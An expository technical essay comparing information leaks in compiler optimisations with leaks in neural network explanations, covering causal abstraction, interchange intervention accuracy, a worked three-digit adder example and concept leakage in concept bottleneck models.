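Mainstream compilers still don't preserve security in general. Barthe (2026) gives constant-time code as a well-known example in *Formalization of Security*, a survey of machine-checked security proofs. Cryptographers write such code so that its branches and memory addresses don't depend on a secret, but compilers often put secret-dependent branches back in. In an example from *obliv-clang* (2026), a function uses bit operations to pick one entry from a table without revealing which. With optimisation on, Clang 21.1.0 compiled this into a branch that depends on the entry's secret position. *obliv-clang* switches off the optimisations that could do this, which may make programs slower.

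Compilers that come with correctness proofs do better. According to Barthe, there are machine-checked proofs that a slightly modified version of CompCert, a verified C compiler, preserves the constant-time property, and that Jasmin, a compiler for cryptographic code, does too. Researchers have also extended Jasmin to overwrite the stack before a sensitive function returns, with a guarantee against an attacker who can see the stack at that moment, which ordinary dead store elimination does not account for.

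Other guarantees cover more properties but still depend on what their models include. In *Misquoted No More*, Andrici, Pribisova and colleagues (2026) built a tool that translates programs from F\*, a language for writing verified software, and proved that the translation satisfies a condition stronger than full abstraction. The tool handles only a small part of F\*, without general recursion, and the proof covers translation only as far as a simple idealised language that can read and write files. An attacker written in that language cannot inspect the leftover contents of memory.

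To limit the damage in C, some researchers split a program into compartments that don't trust one another. Schlosser, Thibault and Hrițcu (2026), in *Blame-aware Recomposition for Secure Compilation Proofs of Low-Level Compartment Isolation*, note that earlier verified compilers for such programs only went as far as an abstract model of memory, in which blocks of data are separate and code is stored elsewhere. On a real machine, all code and data share one range of addresses, so a compartment could guess an address and read another compartment's code. It could also request a byte of memory, call another compartment, request a second byte and compare the two addresses. A gap between them suggests that the other compartment requested memory between the two requests.

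Neither observation appears in the record of calls, returns and outputs that the earlier proofs used. Schlosser and colleagues developed a proof method that still works when an attacker can read code, and they closed the second route by giving each compartment its own region of memory. They then gave a computer-checked proof that one low-level isolation mechanism is secure. Their theorem covers safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens, and they leave stronger guarantees to future work.

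### Checking for a new leak

Deng and Namjoshi showed in *Securing A Compiler Transformation* that no algorithm can check in general whether a compiler's optimisations have introduced a leak, even when the only optimisation is dead store elimination.

One definition of security divides a program's inputs into secret and public ones. A program leaks if two runs with the same public input and different secrets produce different outputs, or if both finish but leave different values in a variable an attacker may see. Removing dead stores is secure if it adds no leaks of this kind. The definition ignores how much information leaks, so the change can still count as secure if the original program exposed the last four digits of a credit card number and the new one exposes all of them.

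Checking correctness is easy by comparison. The checker receives the original program, the new program and a list of the deleted stores. It confirms that the programs are otherwise identical and repeats the standard analysis to make sure nothing could read the deleted values. This takes time polynomial in the size of the programs.

To see why the security check is harder, take any program $R$ with no inputs or outputs, and let $h$ be a secret and $l$ a variable that the attacker can see at the end. Now compare

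$$P:\; R;\; l:=h;\; l:=0 \qquad\qquad Q:\; R;\; l:=h$$

$Q$ is $P$ without its final dead store. If $R$ finishes, $P$ ends with $l=0$ whatever the secret was, while $Q$ ends with the secret in $l$. If $R$ runs forever, neither program reaches the copying step, so neither leaks. The deletion is therefore insecure exactly when $R$ finishes. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a deletion is secure could also decide whether any program finishes, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

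The correctness check avoids this difficulty because deleting a store that nothing reads doesn't change the program's output, whether or not the program ever reaches that point. Deng and Namjoshi also give a more general reason, which is that checking correctness involves comparing single runs, while a leak is a difference between two runs. Still, correctness is easy to check here only because the stores the compiler deleted are known. Whether two arbitrary programs have the same outputs is also undecidable.

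For finite-state programs, whose variables have a limited range of values, an algorithm can always settle the security question. But in an earlier version of the paper, Deng and Namjoshi proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Even for programs without loops, the question is co-NP-complete. No polynomial-time method is known for either case.

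A check can be safe without being perfect. Deng and Namjoshi also give a polynomial-time method that tracks which variables might depend on a secret and deletes a dead store only when it can show that this adds no leak. It would keep `key = 0` in the example above, though it would sometimes also keep stores that it could have deleted. But later steps in the compiler can undo the protection. Most modern compilers convert programs into a form in which every assignment creates a new variable, so `key = 0` puts a zero in a new variable and the old one may still hold the key.

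These theorems are about programs, so they don't show that checking an explanation of a neural network is undecidable or PSPACE-hard. A single pass through a transformer always finishes in a fixed number of steps, so the argument about $R$ doesn't apply. Researchers also have no list of what an explanation deleted, and nobody has marked the network's inputs as secret or public. The results do show that evidence about what remains inside can be hard to get even when evidence of matching outputs is easy to get.

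### Complete for whom?

Researchers who explain a network work upwards from its low-level computation, so they resemble a decompiler, which reconstructs readable code from machine code, more than a compiler. Decompilers can also hide leaks. *Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis* (2025) lists program simplifications that remove leaks. For example, the machine code may read from an address that depends on a secret and then never use the value. An attacker who can watch memory accesses learns about the secret from that read, but a decompiler that drops the unused read produces code without the leak. An analyst who checks only the decompiled code would wrongly conclude that the machine code is safe.

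Requiring a description to satisfy the most powerful observer imaginable is too strict. For compilers, it would rule out nearly all optimisation, because almost any change to the code alters its timing or memory use. D'Silva and colleagues cite a fivefold slowdown when compiled code has to run in step with the source. For neural networks, an observer who cares about every activation would reject every high-level explanation as incomplete.

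Calling an explanation complete therefore has a definite meaning only once someone states what the observer can measure or change. The explanation "it recognises the name and repeats it" is complete for someone who sees only Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the Aunt Sally prompt, but incomplete for Kamath and colleagues, who could also remove features inside the network. Causal abstraction precisely defines one such observer, an experimenter who can swap internal values.

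## Can a leak in an explanation be defined precisely?

Researchers can use causal abstraction to define a leak precisely if they first state which part of the network each step of an explanation refers to. The explanation then predicts what will happen when they change one of those parts. It leaks if a prediction fails because something outside the explanation was also carrying the information.

### Two models and a translation

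The theory treats the network and the explanation as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from other variables. In a network, the variables can be single neurons, and the weights determine the rules. In an explanation, the variables are its concepts or intermediate results. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value, and the variables that depend on it are then recomputed.

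The three-number adder in the Stanford AI Lab post comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* by Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021). S is the sum of the first two numbers. The experimenter takes a base input, (1, 2, 3), and replaces its value of S with the value from a source input, (4, 5, 6). The explanation predicts that the output will then be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

The researcher needs an alignment to say which part of the network holds S. In *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), an alignment assigns each variable of the explanation its own group of network variables and a rule for translating the group's values into a value of that variable. The leftover network variables go into a separate group, which the paper describes as "forgotten".

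An alignment also translates interventions, because fixing a group of neurons at certain values corresponds to fixing the matching variable of the explanation. There are then two ways to get from an intervention on the network to a result in the explanation's terms. One is to intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. The other is to translate the intervention first, and run the explanation with it. In symbols, with $N$ for the network, $H$ for the explanation, $i$ for an intervention on the network, and $\tau$ and $\omega$ for the translations of states and interventions, the requirement is

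$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

If this holds for every intervention that the alignment can translate, the explanation is a causal abstraction of the network. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) calls this requirement a "commutative condition" because intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening.

### A sum that takes two routes

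Now suppose that a network adds three digits using three internal values:

$$h_1 = (1-c)\,x + y, \qquad h_2 = z, \qquad h_3 = c\,x$$

The network outputs the sum of its three hidden values, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. The number $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of x travels through $h_3$. The three values always add up to x + y + z, so the output is correct for any $c$. A researcher proposes that $h_1$ carries x + y, $h_2$ carries z, and the network adds the two. This alignment leaves out $h_3$, so it misses any part of x that travels through it.

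With $c = 0.5$, the experiment goes like this:

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Network's output | Explanation's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (1, 2, 3) | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Source input (4, 5, 6) | 7 | 6 | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| Base, with $h_1$ from the source | 7 | 3 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 12 |
| Base, with $h_3$ from the source | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Base, with $h_1$ and $h_3$ from the source | 7 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 12 |

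The first two rows are ordinary runs, and the explanation passes. In the third row it is off by 1.5. Writing x′ and y′ for the source's digits, the gap between prediction and output is

$$(x'+y'+z) - \big((1-c)x' + y' + z + cx\big) = c\,(x'-x)$$

which here is 0.5 × (4 − 1). The gap doesn't depend on y or z. Only x goes astray, because half of the base's x reached the output through $h_3$ while the experimenter was replacing $h_1$.

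A prediction about a swap can fail because the explanation omits a route, but it can also fail because the explanation is simply false, as an explanation that the network multiplies x and y would be. The last two rows show that $h_3$ is the omitted route. Swapping it alone changes the output, though the explanation gives it no role, and swapping it together with $h_1$ produces the output originally predicted. So a reasonable definition is that an explanation leaks through a part of the network it omits if its predictions fail when the experimenter swaps only the parts it names, and succeed when the experimenter also swaps the omitted part.

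A small change repairs the explanation. Since $h_1 + h_3 = x + y$, the researcher can align S with $h_1$ and $h_3$ together, which makes every prediction correct. This changes where the algorithm is located in the network, but not the algorithm itself. The repaired explanation can leave out the fact that x is split between two values.

The researcher could also describe the network in different coordinates. Let $u = h_1 + h_3$ and keep $h_3$. Then $u$ equals x + y, the output is $u + h_2$, and $h_3$ still holds half of x, but nothing reads it separately. The omitted route is now an unread copy even though the network is the same, so whether an explanation has a leak always depends on the alignment.

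Trained networks seldom keep one concept in one group of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Researchers couldn't find groups of neurons that matched the obvious algorithm, but they did find a match after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer. Translations between network and algorithm need some limit, because without one nearly any algorithm can be made to fit nearly any network.

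Weaker evidence, such as a correlation, would not have revealed the problem with the adder. When $c = 0.5$, $h_1$ has a correlation of 0.95 with $x + y$ over all combinations of digits, so a researcher who only observed the network might well conclude that $h_1$ holds the sum. It can't hold the sum exactly, because $h_1$ equals 1 both when $x = 0$ and $y = 1$ and when $x = 2$ and $y = 0$, although the sums are 1 and 2.

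*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examined 50 networks on a simplified image task and found that accuracy on the usual kind of image couldn't show what information a network was using. The intended explanation mispredicted the results of 52 per cent of the interventions that changed at most two variables.

### Scoring a partial match

The definition so far is all or nothing, and few explanations of trained networks would pass. Researchers therefore usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the explanation give the same output. For $K$ pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, it is

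$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbb{1}\big[\,N_{b\leftarrow s} = H_{b\leftarrow s}\,\big]$$

where $N_{b\leftarrow s}$ and $H_{b\leftarrow s}$ are the two outputs after the swap, and the bracket counts 1 if they agree and 0 if not.

For the adder with $c = 0.5$ and random digits from 0 to 9, swaps of $h_1$ succeed only when the two inputs have the same x. This is true of one pair in ten, so the score is 10 per cent even though the network gets every sum right.

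In practice the scores fall in between. In their main 2021 experiment, Geiger and colleagues used a version of BERT that judged logical relations between sentences with 88 per cent accuracy. Swaps showed that it partly had the structure of an algorithm for the task. A simpler network with 46 per cent accuracy showed no such structure.

Interchange intervention accuracy counts failures but doesn't measure their size. If $c$ were 0.05, so that only a twentieth of $x$ went through $h_3$, the adder would still score 10 per cent, because 11.85 and 10.5 both count as failures when the prediction is 12.

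Approximate abstraction is the more general idea. In Geiger and colleagues' 2023 version, a researcher chooses a measure of distance between the two results, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic that summarises the distances, such as the average. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case in which the measure is whether the outputs agree and the statistic is the average.

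With random digits and the numerical difference as the distance, the adder's average error is 1.65 for $c = 0.5$ and 0.165 for $c = 0.05$, so the smaller leak now looks ten times smaller, as it should. An earlier definition used the largest distance instead of the average, which gives 4.5 and 0.45. With the maximum, a rare but serious failure can't be averaged away over thousands of successes. But nobody can try every intervention on a large network, so in practice an experimenter knows only the largest error found so far.

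The choice of what counts as agreement can remove a leak. *PLOT* (2026) defines the score with "task-dependent output agreement", which leaves that choice to the researcher. If the researcher rounds the adder's output to the nearest whole number, then with $c = 0.05$ the error never exceeds 0.45, so every swap succeeds and the score rises from 10 to 100 per cent. The network hasn't changed, and $h_3$ still carries a twentieth of x, but the explanation is complete for an observer who sees only rounded answers. The same can happen with a language model if the experimenter records only its top-ranked token and ignores smaller shifts in probability.

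### Two inputs with the same x

Even with exact outputs, an experimenter can miss the route through $h_3$ by choosing the wrong inputs. With (4, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, swapping $h_1$ gives 7 + 3 + 2 = 12, and the explanation also predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The error, $c(x'-x)$, is zero because both inputs start with 4. If the two inputs in every test pair have the same first digit, the explanation scores 100 per cent for any value of $c$.

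Nobody would deliberately test an adder like this, but it is easier to do by accident with language models, since experimenters often build their inputs from a template and vary one or two words. Any information that stays the same across the template can take any route through the network without affecting the score. Geiger and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, where base and source are the same input, interchange intervention accuracy is just ordinary accuracy. A score of 98 per cent therefore means little unless the researcher reports which input pairs were used.

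Varying x would solve the problem here. A more direct check is to swap the parts that the explanation ignores, as in the fourth row of the table. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built this check into *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 small transformers that contain known algorithms, for testing explanation methods. An earlier technique trained such networks by swapping the parts aligned with the algorithm and rewarding the right output. It never swapped the unaligned parts, which had large effects on the output in some of the resulting networks. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the output when these parts were swapped. They also defined a strict version of interchange intervention accuracy that measures how often the output stays the same after such a swap.

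A network can pass every swap of its aligned parts while other parts still affect the output, for example if the effects of those other parts cancel out. Suppose the adder stored x + y in $h_1$ and z in $h_2$, as the explanation claims, but also added x in one place and subtracted it in another. Swapping $h_1$ would always give the predicted answer, because the two extra terms would still sum to zero. Swapping only one of the extra terms would change the output.

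Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the strict check can also miss an unaligned part if it contributes the same amount on every input. In a network that computes 3x + 2, for example, such a part could supply the 2, and replacing its value with the one from another run would change nothing.

### Data that is present but not used

The other way to miss $h_3$ is of a different kind, because here it isn't clear that the experimenter has missed anything. Suppose the network computes

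$$h_1 = x + y, \qquad h_2 = z, \qquad h_3 = x$$

and outputs $h_1 + h_2$. The third value is a perfect copy of x, and nothing reads it. Every swap of $h_1$ gives the predicted answer and every swap of $h_3$ leaves the output alone. The explanation is an exact causal abstraction of this network, although it omits a place where x is stored.

Geiger and colleagues gave a similar example in 2021 to show the limits of probing. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read some property off a network's activations. The network in their example has three internal values, x + y, x + y + z and z, and its output depends only on the second. A probe would recover x + y from the first value without error. But the network adds the three digits in a single step and never uses the partial sum, so the two-step explanation, in which it adds x and y and then adds z, would be wrong.

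Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

The point holds for language models as well. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine copying a language model and adding one neuron, which takes the value −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy and the original produce the same output for every input. Gender is easy to read from the new neuron and plays no part, at that place, in what the model writes. (Sutter and colleagues go on to argue that a badly chosen intervention can make even this neuron look important, so passing the swaps is necessary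 for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.)

Philosophers have made a similar distinction when defining what it takes for part of a system to represent something. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions in their 2025 paper: the part must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. A variable that records whether two faces have the same expression meets all three if setting it to "different" for two smiling faces makes the system give the answer that would be right if their expressions differed. The unread copy of x meets only the first condition.

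"Not used" always means not used on some set of inputs. If the same network also had to answer "What was the first number?", it might read $h_3$ to do so, and swaps during addition would not reveal this.

Whether an unread copy matters also depends on the observer. The program never reads the secret key that a compiler leaves in memory, but an attacker might. Unread copies likewise matter to someone worried about who can extract private information from a model's activations. They are irrelevant to explaining why the model gave an answer, which is what causal abstraction is designed to do.

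### Tests from outside and tests from inside

Causal abstraction resembles full abstraction in requiring matching behaviour under every test in a class. The tests are program contexts for compilers and interventions on the aligned variables for explanations. These interventions overwrite values inside the network.

The two standards differ in how they treat a test that has no counterpart at the higher level. A compiler fails full abstraction if C code can read a bank balance that was private in Java. Replacing $h_3$ alone is a comparable test, since no variable in the explanation corresponds to $h_3$, but the usual swaps never include this test. Unless the experimenter adds something like Gupta and colleagues' strict check, $h_3$ can be detected only through the errors it causes in predictions about $h_1$.

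### What an explanation may ignore

Causal abstraction permits three kinds of omission. In a 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues proved that every alignment amounts to dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that the explanation treats as the same. A small network that they and others built by hand uses all three.

Its task is a version of the one about pairs of objects. It receives four digits, each 0 or 1, and has to decide whether the first two are the same, whether the last two are the same, and whether those two results agree. For 0, 1, 1, 0 the answer is yes, because the digits in each pair differ. The obvious explanation has one variable for each pair's result and one for the answer.

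The network has two hidden layers of four neurons. In the first layer, one neuron is active if the first digit is larger than the second, and another is active if it is smaller. The other two neurons do the same for the last pair of digits. The explanation merges each pair of neurons into one variable, "same" or "different". It also merges values, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) both count as "different" although they activate different neurons.

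The explanation omits the second hidden layer, even though the output depends on that layer and swapping its neurons can change the answer. The explanation is still an exact causal abstraction, because everything in the second layer comes from the first. When an experimenter replaces the first verdict, the second layer passes the new one on, and the answer changes as predicted.

So an explanation can omit a part that carries information and still not leak. The second layer lies between the verdicts and the answer, and the explanation already includes that connection. In the adder, by contrast, $h_3$ carries x around the variable that is supposed to contain it. The strict check can raise false alarms about harmless omissions. Applied to the hidden layer, it would report an effect on the output even though none of the explanation's predictions is wrong.

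Defenders of causal abstraction regard this freedom to omit details as the purpose of the theory, since a full account of the individual numbers wouldn't help anyone understand the network. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues described an abstraction as a model that ignores some distinctions in a causally consistent way. Causal consistency distinguishes an abstraction from a convenient story, because the researcher can omit any detail, but only if the remaining variables still respond to interventions as the explanation predicts.

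Omitting detail can even make an explanation more accurate. Philosophers use the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked at a target because the target was crimson suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one, which is false. Saying that it pecked because the target was red gives less information about the target but a better idea of what the bird would do with other targets. Geiger and colleagues use this example to argue that a cause should be described at a level of detail that fits its effect.

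Passing the test doesn't make an explanation good. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the network's own circuit always counts as an explanation of itself. It omits nothing, but it is no easier to understand. At the other extreme, any network can be described as a single box that turns inputs into outputs. This description can't leak because it has no internal variables to swap, but it also doesn't explain how the network works. A useful explanation has to describe something inside the network, and so it risks leaking.

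Geiger and colleagues accept in the same 2025 paper that an explanation can match a network on a fixed task without being very explanatory. People usually want to predict how a system will behave on untried inputs or after further training, and a match found on a narrow set of inputs may not hold in those cases. For example, an explanation of how the network adds today can safely leave out the unread copy of x in $h_3$. But further training could connect $h_3$ to the output, and someone trying to predict that change would want to know that the copy exists.

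## Does information travel under the wrong label or in unexpected places?

In the adder, part of x travelled through $h_3$, which the explanation left out. Information can also travel through a component that the explanation names, if that component carries more than its label describes. The clearest evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, which must make predictions through a list of named concepts.

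### One score, two messages

A concept bottleneck model has two stages. As *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) defines it, the first stage $g$ turns an input $x$, such as a photograph, into one score per concept, and the second stage $f$ turns those scores into a prediction:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

People choose the concepts in advance and label the training examples with them. The second stage receives only the concept scores, which seems to rule out any route for information that the explanation omits. If a model identifies birds from "red wing" and "hooked beak", a user who reads those two scores should see everything the second stage received.

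That is true only if the user pays attention to the exact numbers, and people usually read any score above 0.5 as a yes. Suppose "red wing" is the only concept on the list, and the model has to distinguish two species that differ only in their beaks. In both species, half the birds have red wings, so someone who knew only the wing colour would have to guess. The first stage could still produce these scores:

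| | Straight beak | Hooked beak |
|---|---|---|
| Wings not red | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Red wings | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the model gets the concept right every time. Both 0.7 and 0.9 mean "yes, red wings". But the second stage can learn that 0.9 goes with a hooked beak and 0.7 with a straight one, so a score labeled only as wing color also carries beak shape. The second stage then identifies every bird correctly.

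In causal abstraction terms, the explanation merges 0.7 and 0.9 into a single value, although the network treats them differently. According to the explanation, swapping one for the other should change nothing, but it changes the predicted species.

Correcting the model causes the same problem. One attraction of these models is that an expert can correct a concept by overwriting its score, here with 1 for red wings and 0 for any other colour. Even when the new score is accurate, overwriting the old one erases the information it carried about the beak, and the model's accuracy falls from 100 per cent to 50 per cent.

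### Defining concept leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two kinds of leakage using mutual information. The entropy $H(B)$ is the uncertainty about $B$, and the mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces it. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ the model's score for it, and $Y$ the label the model must predict.

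Task leakage occurs when a score carries more information about the label than the true concept does. Inter-concept leakage occurs when two scores carry more information about each other than the true concepts do:

$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y), \qquad I(\hat C_i;\hat C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$$

Only the excess counts, because real concepts are often related. To compare models, Parisini and colleagues scale both kinds to lie between 0 and 1. For task leakage, they divide by the entropy of the label:

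$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat C_i;Y)-I(C_i;Y)}{H(Y)}\right)$$

For inter-concept leakage, the scaling uses the entropies of both quantities. With $r$ for the scaled mutual information, the score is

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ r(\hat C_i,\hat C_j) - r(C_i,C_j)\big), \qquad r(A,B) = \frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}$$

In the bird example, the true wing colour carries no information about the species, while the wing score carries one bit, which is enough to identify the species. Task leakage is therefore 1, the maximum. If "hooked beak" were also on the list, with a score of exactly 0 or 1, the wing score would share one bit with the beak score, although the true concepts share none. The wing score has an entropy of two bits and the beak score one, so inter-concept leakage would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

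Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a different measure, which is how much all the scores together add for someone who already knows all the true concepts:

$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C) = H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid \hat C, C)$$

Makonnen and colleagues' measure can disagree with Parisini and colleagues' task leakage. With only "red wing" on the list, Makonnen and colleagues' measure is one bit. Adding "hooked beak" reduces it to zero, because the true concepts now determine the species, but the task leakage of the wing score is still 1. Makonnen and colleagues' measure is useful for checking whether the list is missing something, while task leakage is better for someone about to overwrite a single score.

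Neither quantity is easy to estimate. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the concepts and scores together, then compare their errors. They tested this mainly on synthetic data in which they could control the leakage. The estimates mostly moved in the right direction, but a few were negative, which the true quantity cannot be. Both measures also cover only what information the scores contain, not whether the second stage uses it.

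### The discoveries of 2021

There are three ways to train the two stages. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of an already trained first stage. In joint training, both stages learn at once, and $\lambda$ sets how much correct concepts count relative to correct labels. Joint training rewards the first stage for putting anything useful into the scores, so it is the most obvious place to look for leakage.

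In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested whether a concept's score can carry other information, using 36,369 knee X-rays graded for arthritis severity. They trained each model with only one of the ten clinical concepts in the data. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, lower than perfect knowledge of their only concept would allow, so other information must have reached the second stage through the score.

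The error of models trained sequentially or independently mostly stayed close to that of the true concept. Margeloiu and colleagues reasoned that when the first stage is trained without the labels, nothing in its training rewards including extra information about them.

Information can leak through concepts even when training gives the model no incentive to leak it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues sequentially trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the data contained no fours or fives, so the correct answer to both was always no. A second stage given only those correct answers would be right half the time, but the actual second stage was right 69 per cent of the time.

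This happens because a score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so even the digits classified as "not a 4" get different scores, and that variation preserves something about the digit's shape. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone is enough to tell odd from even 86 per cent of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries. These leaked too, and the leakage increased with the number of concepts.

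In both studies the model used the extra information, since its predictions were better than the true concepts alone would allow. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues tested separately whether the extra information was present and whether the model used it. The label depended on whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, and the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. They scored predictions with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A network given the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875, while the bottleneck model reached 0.999, so the bottleneck model was using information about the third number. Each of the model's two concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, so both contained information about it.

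Mahinpei and colleagues tried to fix this by giving the model a spare, unlabelled score to hold whatever the list was missing. The spare score didn't reliably capture the missing concept, and sometimes held information about the other two. Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated didn't help enough, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

### Equal accuracy, unequal leakage

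Checking that a model gets its concepts right doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, with the same design but different values of $\lambda$. Both got every concept and label right, to three decimal places. The researchers then replaced all the concept scores with the true concepts. One model was as accurate as the true concepts allow, but the other was 67 percentage points less accurate than that. Since only the scores changed, the second model's predictions must have depended on something in them besides the correct concepts.

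They repeated the test on other synthetic data, bird photographs and images of skin lesions. Models with more task leakage tended to lose more accuracy when the true concepts replaced their scores. The correlations ranged from 0.49 for the skin lesions to 0.84 for the shapes.

Leakage was worse in 14 of 15 comparisons when the concept list was incomplete, and in 7 of 9 when the second stage was too simple for the task. If the second stage can only add up weighted scores and the true rule is more complicated, the first stage can compute part of that rule and pass on the result in the scores. A larger $\lambda$ reduced leakage up to a point but never eliminated it.

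In a medical example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of those concepts. If the model has learned to encode signs of spread in the tumour grade score, a doctor who corrects the grade will change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

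### What it costs to close the route

The simplest remedy is to train the second stage on true concepts and give it only yes or no answers, not the scores behind them. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by construction. Mahinpei and colleagues were more cautious because they found that enough yes or no answers can reveal a surprising amount about an image.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep continuous scores but add a penalty during training. A small extra component predicts each score from the true concept alone, and the penalty applies to any difference between the prediction and the score. This pushes $I(\hat C_i; X\mid C_i)$ towards zero, where the score gives no information about the image $X$ beyond what the true concept gives. In the bird example, the penalty would push 0.7 and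 0.9 towards each other.

To test the penalty, they left some relevant factors off the concept list and measured how much of the remaining uncertainty about those factors the scores removed. The table compares ordinary concept bottleneck models with models that use the strictest version of the penalty. All figures are percentages.

| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strict | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strict |
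|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (shapes) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On MPI3D and Shapes3D, the strict penalty removed all the leakage and most of the accuracy. The models still got every concept right, so the penalty hadn't damaged the concepts. The listed concepts contain little information about the shape the model has to name, and the ordinary model had been getting nearly all its answers from information that wasn't on the list. A milder penalty on MPI3D left 10.7 per cent leakage and 92.7 per cent accuracy. On CIFAR-10, even the strict penalty hardly reduced the leakage.

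Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by training classifiers to predict the missing factors from the scores. The leakage figures therefore show only that the information was present. The loss of accuracy is the evidence that it was used. Some of the information had no apparent use. In MPI3D, the ordinary model's scores removed 7.4 per cent of the uncertainty about a factor unrelated to the label.

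### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, June 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model restricted to an incomplete list makes avoidable mistakes.

The paper defends only what it calls benign leakage. Suppose that each concept's representation splits into a part $\bar C_i$, which a user's correction changes, and a remainder $R_i$, which the correction leaves alone. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

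$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C), \qquad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

Here $R$ stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript $-i$ means every concept except the $i$th. The first condition, sufficiency, requires the remainders to contain any information in the image that helps predict the label but isn't in the concepts. The second, localization, requires whatever concept $i$ adds to the prediction to be in $\bar C_i$, where a correction can change it. The wing score fails because one number encodes both wing and beak, so correcting the wing erases the information about the beak. A model with a separate, unlabelled number for the beak could pass.

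Espinosa Zarlenga encourages benign leakage by adding a penalty for wrong predictions made after every concept has been set to its true value. The paper proves that this leads to sufficiency if corrections are already localized and the second stage is flexible enough. There is no such proof for localization, but Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that training favours simple solutions, and that reading a concept where the correction puts it is simpler for a network than encoding it again somewhere else.

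The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of their 112 concepts. One model had 500 unlabelled numbers alongside its 22 concept scores, which gave it ample room to leak information. It identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained model without the extra numbers. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well. The leaky model also became more accurate when users supplied true concepts, while a similar model trained without the new penalty hardly improved.

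Espinosa Zarlenga then compared how the two models used their concepts. The second stage was a weighted sum, so the comparison used the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.31 of these with the independently trained one. Two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45, so by this measure the leaky model hardly differed from an independently trained one.

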